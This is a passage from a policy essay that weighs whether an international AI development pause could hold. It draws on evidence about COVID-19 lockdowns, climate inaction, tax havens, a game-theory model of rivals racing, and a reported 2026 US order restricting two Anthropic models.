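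The pandemic did eventually contribute to a limited pause, but Trump's order came more than five years after the outbreak, stopped only research that depended on federal money, and did not bind other governments. AI companies do not rely on federal grants, so an equivalent order would barely affect them.

Governments mostly did not treat global warming as an emergency after the lockdowns, although climate campaigners argued in 2020 that shutting down much of the economy for a virus showed they could. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by about 5% in 2020, recovered almost completely in 2021 and have since reached new records. Some governments passed major climate laws, including the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, but that law mainly subsidised clean energy, and Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025.

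*Normalcy Bias* (Nick King, Resilience, 2026) partly blames inaction on people's tendency to assume that life will continue as normal. It contrasts three decades of disappointing climate conferences with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American and Soviet leaders backed away from nuclear war. The crisis is a good counterexample to the idea that governments act only after a disaster. But the Americans had photographs of the missiles, and both governments knew from Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon could do.

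The failure of the climate argument is a bad sign for the AI version, since both dangers are hard to see and countries are tempted to leave the sacrifices to others. AI should be easier in one respect, because a pause would let people keep using the AI models they already have, while replacing fossil fuels affects how nearly everyone travels and heats their home. Most of the immediate losses from a pause would fall on AI companies, their investors and governments that want more powerful systems.

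### The US restrictions of June 2026

The US government acted fast when it imposed the restrictions on Anthropic that commenters on Grace's 2026 article cited. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, with Mythos available only to a limited group. On Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees there.

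Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its power to control exports on national security grounds. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that evening. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary system for vetting new models before release.

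The June order restricted the use of two finished models but did not stop AI development. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company mentioned no limit on training new ones in its account of the order. Barring foreign employees from the two models may still have slowed some work at the company.

One commenter argued that the government could go further just as quickly, getting 80% of the way to a domestic pause by telling the largest American companies to stop and working out the details later. An agreement with China would take longer, but the commenter doubted that China would catch up completely in the meantime, and said the United States could threaten to restart if China refused to negotiate. If China was only about six months behind, as MIRI estimated, there would be little time for those talks.

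Anthropic understood that the US government issued the order because officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company said that it knew of no harmful result, and that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. If that account is right, the government acted within days on a technical danger that most people could not see and that had not killed anyone. This counts against the view that only a visible disaster can make governments act on AI. But the order was meant to keep foreigners from getting an American technology. A government with that aim has good reason to keep building better models at home, and its order gives China no reason to stop building its own.

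## Did the restrictions hold, and would an AI pause hold?

An AI pause might have to last for decades, so it matters how long the lockdowns held as well as how quickly governments imposed them. Most people stayed at home in the spring of 2020, but fear of the virus seems to have kept many of them there whatever the law required. AI developers may not have a similar reason to stop.

### How much the law added

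In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Goolsbee and Syverson used phone location records to count customers' visits to 2.25 million American businesses from March to mid-May 2020. Visits had fallen by 60% by mid-April. Local outbreaks both frightened customers and prompted officials to act, so a simple comparison of places and weeks with and without stay-at-home orders would make the orders appear responsible for most of this fall. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared similar businesses in the same local economy on either side of a legal boundary. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf in neighbouring Iowa were not.

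Businesses lost most of their customers whether or not they were under a lockdown order. The orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits. Visits fell by about 8% when officials imposed an order and rose by about 5% when they lifted it. Customers also seemed to be avoiding crowds. *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that visits fell by 70% at the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry and by 45% at the quietest fifth.

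This method probably understates the orders' combined effect. If the Illinois order convinced people in Iowa that the virus was serious, the comparison counts their reaction as private fear. In *Interdependent program evaluation*, Zhao, Holtz and Aral (2021) combined data from 22 million phones with a map of Facebook friendships between counties. They estimated that a state's own lockdown reduced movement there by 3–4%, while lockdowns in all the other states reduced it by a further 8–14%.

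Estimates based on jobs also attribute a larger effect to the law. *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* cites a finding that state policies caused 60% of the fall in the US employment rate between January and April 2020. Goolsbee and Syverson object that the fall may have begun before the policies did. Even if the higher estimate is right, governments were mostly asking people to do more of what many had already started doing.

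### How long people kept it up

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone data from 124 to track behaviour from March to December 2020. For each country, it compared later behaviour with behaviour in the first 30 days after the first compulsory measure, adjusting for changes in the rules.

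Five to six months after that first measure, self-reported distancing had fallen by 15%. In the phone data, the extra time people spent at home had fallen further, by 44% from its level in the first month. Distancing regained less than a fifth of its losses in the autumn. Mask-wearing, which is much less of a burden, kept rising. The decline in distancing was smaller in countries where people tend to trust one another, but trust in government made little difference.

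Petherick and colleagues could not say why people relaxed, but weariness is one possible reason. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, which draws on surveys of more than 34,000 people in Denmark and Germany, found that those who were more tired of the precautions followed them less. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which making a lockdown longer reduced public support, while making it more extensive reduced support only a little. These findings are discouraging for an AI pause meant to last decades, although it would not require most people to change their behaviour. It would be a burden on the companies it did restrict, and burdensome precautions were the ones that faded in 2020.

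### The countries that refused

Sweden is the best-known holdout. *The reproduction number of COVID-19 and its correlation with public health interventions* notes that its policymakers, instead of enforcing limits, encouraged people to take responsibility for their own health. Sweden did ban gatherings of more than 50 people and move teaching for older pupils online. By the end of 2020 it had recorded about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway, but over the whole pandemic its excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. An official Swedish commission concluded in 2022 that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that the government should have acted earlier and more forcefully.

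Some regions within countries also held out. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* contrasts California's mandatory order with Utah's voluntary one and with Arkansas, which had none.

Other leaders denied the danger. President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil called COVID-19 a "little flu" and fought the governors who imposed restrictions. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus dismissed the alarm as a "psychosis". Tanzania's government stopped publishing case numbers in spring 2020, and in June President John Magufuli declared the country free of the virus.

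Weaker controls in one place could harm people in neighbouring places. *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* estimates that poorer control in Northern Ireland caused between 7,186 and 9,611 extra cases in the five border counties of the Republic of Ireland during the first year. That was 26–35% of all cases in those counties, but only 3–4% of the national total. *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* (Ruktanonchai, Floyd and colleagues, 2020) modelled the effect of one country lifting its restrictions while the rest of Europe kept theirs for another four weeks. In the model's worst case, France lifted its restrictions early and a second continental epidemic arrived 35 days sooner. Early lifting by small or poorly connected countries made little difference.

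It is harder to show that governments which denied the danger harmed other countries. The Gamma variant emerged in Brazil and spread to dozens of countries, but two other dangerous variants were first found in Britain and South Africa, which had both locked down.

Governments could also protect themselves from a neighbour's choices. *From Diversity to Coordination* points out that laxer Dutch rules would put Belgians at some risk if Dutch residents could travel freely, and that governments responded by bringing back border controls. When Norway and Denmark reopened to each other in June 2020, they kept restrictions on most visitors from Sweden. A holdout therefore made lockdowns elsewhere less effective but not pointless. If advocates of a pause are right about superintelligence, a single holdout that built it could endanger everyone, and closing borders would not help.

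### The backlash

Protests against the lockdowns began within weeks. In April 2020 thousands of people blocked the streets around Michigan's Capitol with their cars, and two weeks later armed demonstrators entered the building. Tens of thousands marched in Berlin that August, and a curfew set off riots in Dutch cities in January 2021. China kept using lockdowns much longer than most countries. In November 2022 people protested in several of its largest cities, and the government abandoned most of its restrictions the following month.

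In the United States, opponents of the restrictions changed the law. Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020, and Michigan's ruled in October that the governor had issued emergency orders for months without authority. In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters limited a governor's disaster declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it. By that September, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened public health powers.

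The public is less hostile to the restrictions than these laws suggest. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in October 2024 about the restrictions in their area, 44% said they had been about right, 38% would have preferred fewer and 18% would have preferred more. A determined minority still got the rules changed in many states.

Experts still disagree about what the lockdowns achieved. A Royal Society review in 2023 found that distancing measures reduced transmission. A meta-analysis by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke concluded that the lockdowns of spring 2020 prevented very few deaths, though critics objected to how they chose and weighted the studies. Britain's official inquiry blamed the government for locking down too late, but also said earlier, milder measures might have made the first lockdown unnecessary. People might argue about an AI pause for even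 longer, because if it worked, the disaster it was meant to prevent would never happen.

### Would rivals stay in a pause?

People who stayed at home in 2020 reduced their own risk of infection, even if their neighbours went out. A developer who stops work on AI gets much less protection if a rival continues, and might lose a great deal. Grace uses a simple game theory model to examine when stopping would still make sense.

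Two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI. A side gives up 1 unit to build. If only one side builds, it takes 10 units from the other. But if either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 units and neither takes anything from the other.

A side that builds alone pays 1, then has an equal chance of gaining or losing 10, so its average result is −1. The side that stopped loses 10 either way. If both build, each pays 1 and has a 50% chance of losing 10, which averages −6. The results for one side are:

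| | The other side stops | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| This side stops | 0 | −10 |
| This side builds | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by matching the other. Stopping is better if the other side stops (0 instead of −1), and building is better if the other side builds (−6 instead of −10). A pause that both sides joined would therefore be stable, but so would a race, because in either case neither side could gain by changing course alone.

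The best choice in this game depends on the risk of disaster, *p*. Building alone gives an average payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 45%. Each side would then want to build regardless of what the other did. Above 90%, neither would want to build even if the other was building. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk of human extinction at 5–10%, which would produce a race in this game. But she made up the payoffs, and a loss of 10 units greatly understates how bad extinction would be. If disaster meant losing more than 80 units, building alone would have a negative average payoff even at a 10% risk.

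In Grace's original version, with a 50% risk, a side does better to stop only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the other is building. Two governments could therefore both prefer a pause and still race because neither could check on the other. The inspections in MIRI's draft are meant to let them check.

Grace also notes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, a point that Americans who worry about China tend to miss.

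### Tax havens and permanent bans

Barnett is more pessimistic about holdouts, which he compares to tax havens in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Governments have a common interest in taxing capital, but a country that taxes it less attracts capital from the others, and repeated international efforts have not ended the practice. He expects a country that defected from an AI pause to gain far more than a tax haven does.

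The comparison with tax havens has held up fairly well. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in 2025 the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. But frontier AI needs chips that very few companies can make, whereas a tax haven needs little more than a law and some banks.

Barnett thinks this obstacle will shrink. He estimates that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft, and in 2023 he put the cost of that much computing at around $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two to three years. Even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, prices could return to their old level within a decade. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

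He also has the opposite worry, that governments might never lift the pause. In 2023 he estimated a 10–50% chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. His example is Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out.

The lockdowns are a counterexample, since governments lifted nearly all of them within months, and even China's ended after less than three years. But lockdowns disrupted voters' lives every day, so voters pressed for them to end, and vaccines later gave governments a reason to lift them. An AI pause would have no obvious equivalent of a vaccine, and most voters would have less reason to complain. Both differences would make a pause easier to keep in place than a lockdown, even after it should have ended.

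### Who would bear the cost

Some advocates think a pause would avoid the kind of backlash that lockdowns faced because it would restrict so few people. One commenter on *AI pause the case for ASAP* predicted that a pause would become an abstract political question and visibly affect almost no one.

This is mostly right about daily life. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and they could keep using it during a pause. They would lose only possible improvements, which are easier to give up than going to school or attending a family funeral. Governments would also have far fewer people to watch than in 2020, when they tried to keep billions at home.

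The reply is less convincing about the financial losses a pause would cause. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, largely on data centres and their chips. Investors are paying for models that do not exist yet, so a credible pause would probably cause share prices to fall sharply. Nvidia alone made up more than 7% of the S&P 500 index of large American companies at the end of 2025, so many people with a pension would lose money. Bauer's article in The Patriot Post already appeals to them by contrasting the boom in construction jobs and retirement savings with what he calls a panic about AI.

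A pause would be less likely than a lockdown to cause mass street protests, but its opponents would be richer and better organised. Restaurant and gym owners lost a great deal in 2020, but few could afford to lobby a government for years.

### Would a first pause make a second easier?

Grace claimed that doing something once makes it much easier to do again, and a commenter raised COVID-19 as a possible counterexample. The commenter thought that a measure becomes easier to repeat only if people agree, both at the time and afterwards, that it was effective and fair, and added that opponents of the restrictions had had years to organise. The commenter called this a personal impression and was much less sure that it applied to AI.

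Others disagreed. One commenter argued that people still remember how to adapt to restrictions and would take a more dangerous virus more seriously. Another pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that helped companies develop and mass-produce vaccines within a year, as a model for next time. A third worried that a pause that came too early, while the risk still seemed low, could discredit the idea if it let China catch up or achieved little. This commenter saw a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

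The new state laws support the sceptic, because they leave many American officials with less power to respond to a pandemic than they had in 2020, even though scientists may now know more about pandemics. But those laws concern public health and would not stop the federal government from restricting chips or AI companies. A first AI pause would also leave behind trained inspectors and registers of chips that a second pause could use, whereas the lockdowns left much less that could be reused.

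Memories of the lockdowns may matter more to an AI pause than the laws do. Bauer, who likened fear of AI to COVID-19, argues that there is "no going back" on AI because China would benefit if the United States slowed down. In *AI Is COVID 2.0*, an article for the conservative magazine American Thinker, Shurk (2026) describes the pandemic response as an operation for mass surveillance, censorship and control, and argues that emergencies are exactly when the Bill of Rights matters. Shurk also calls COVID-19 "a harsh flu", although it killed more than a million Americans.

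Writing for the Brownstone Institute, which was founded to oppose lockdowns, Bate makes a more careful case in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*. He accepts that AI could be dangerous, but thinks that during the pandemic institutions rewarded confidence over humility and were slow to admit mistakes. He argues that only governments and international bodies could halt AI, and they are the institutions he least trusts to give up such a power afterwards. He thinks liability, competition and reputation place real though imperfect limits on private companies, while governments acting to prevent a catastrophe face weaker checks.

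The limits on companies work best on harms that a company survives and can pay for, so they offer little protection against extinction. American courts, legislatures and voters did take back emergency powers, but Bate's distrust is still reasonable for a pause, because inspectors would have to monitor computing for decades and the public would struggle to tell whether the danger had passed.
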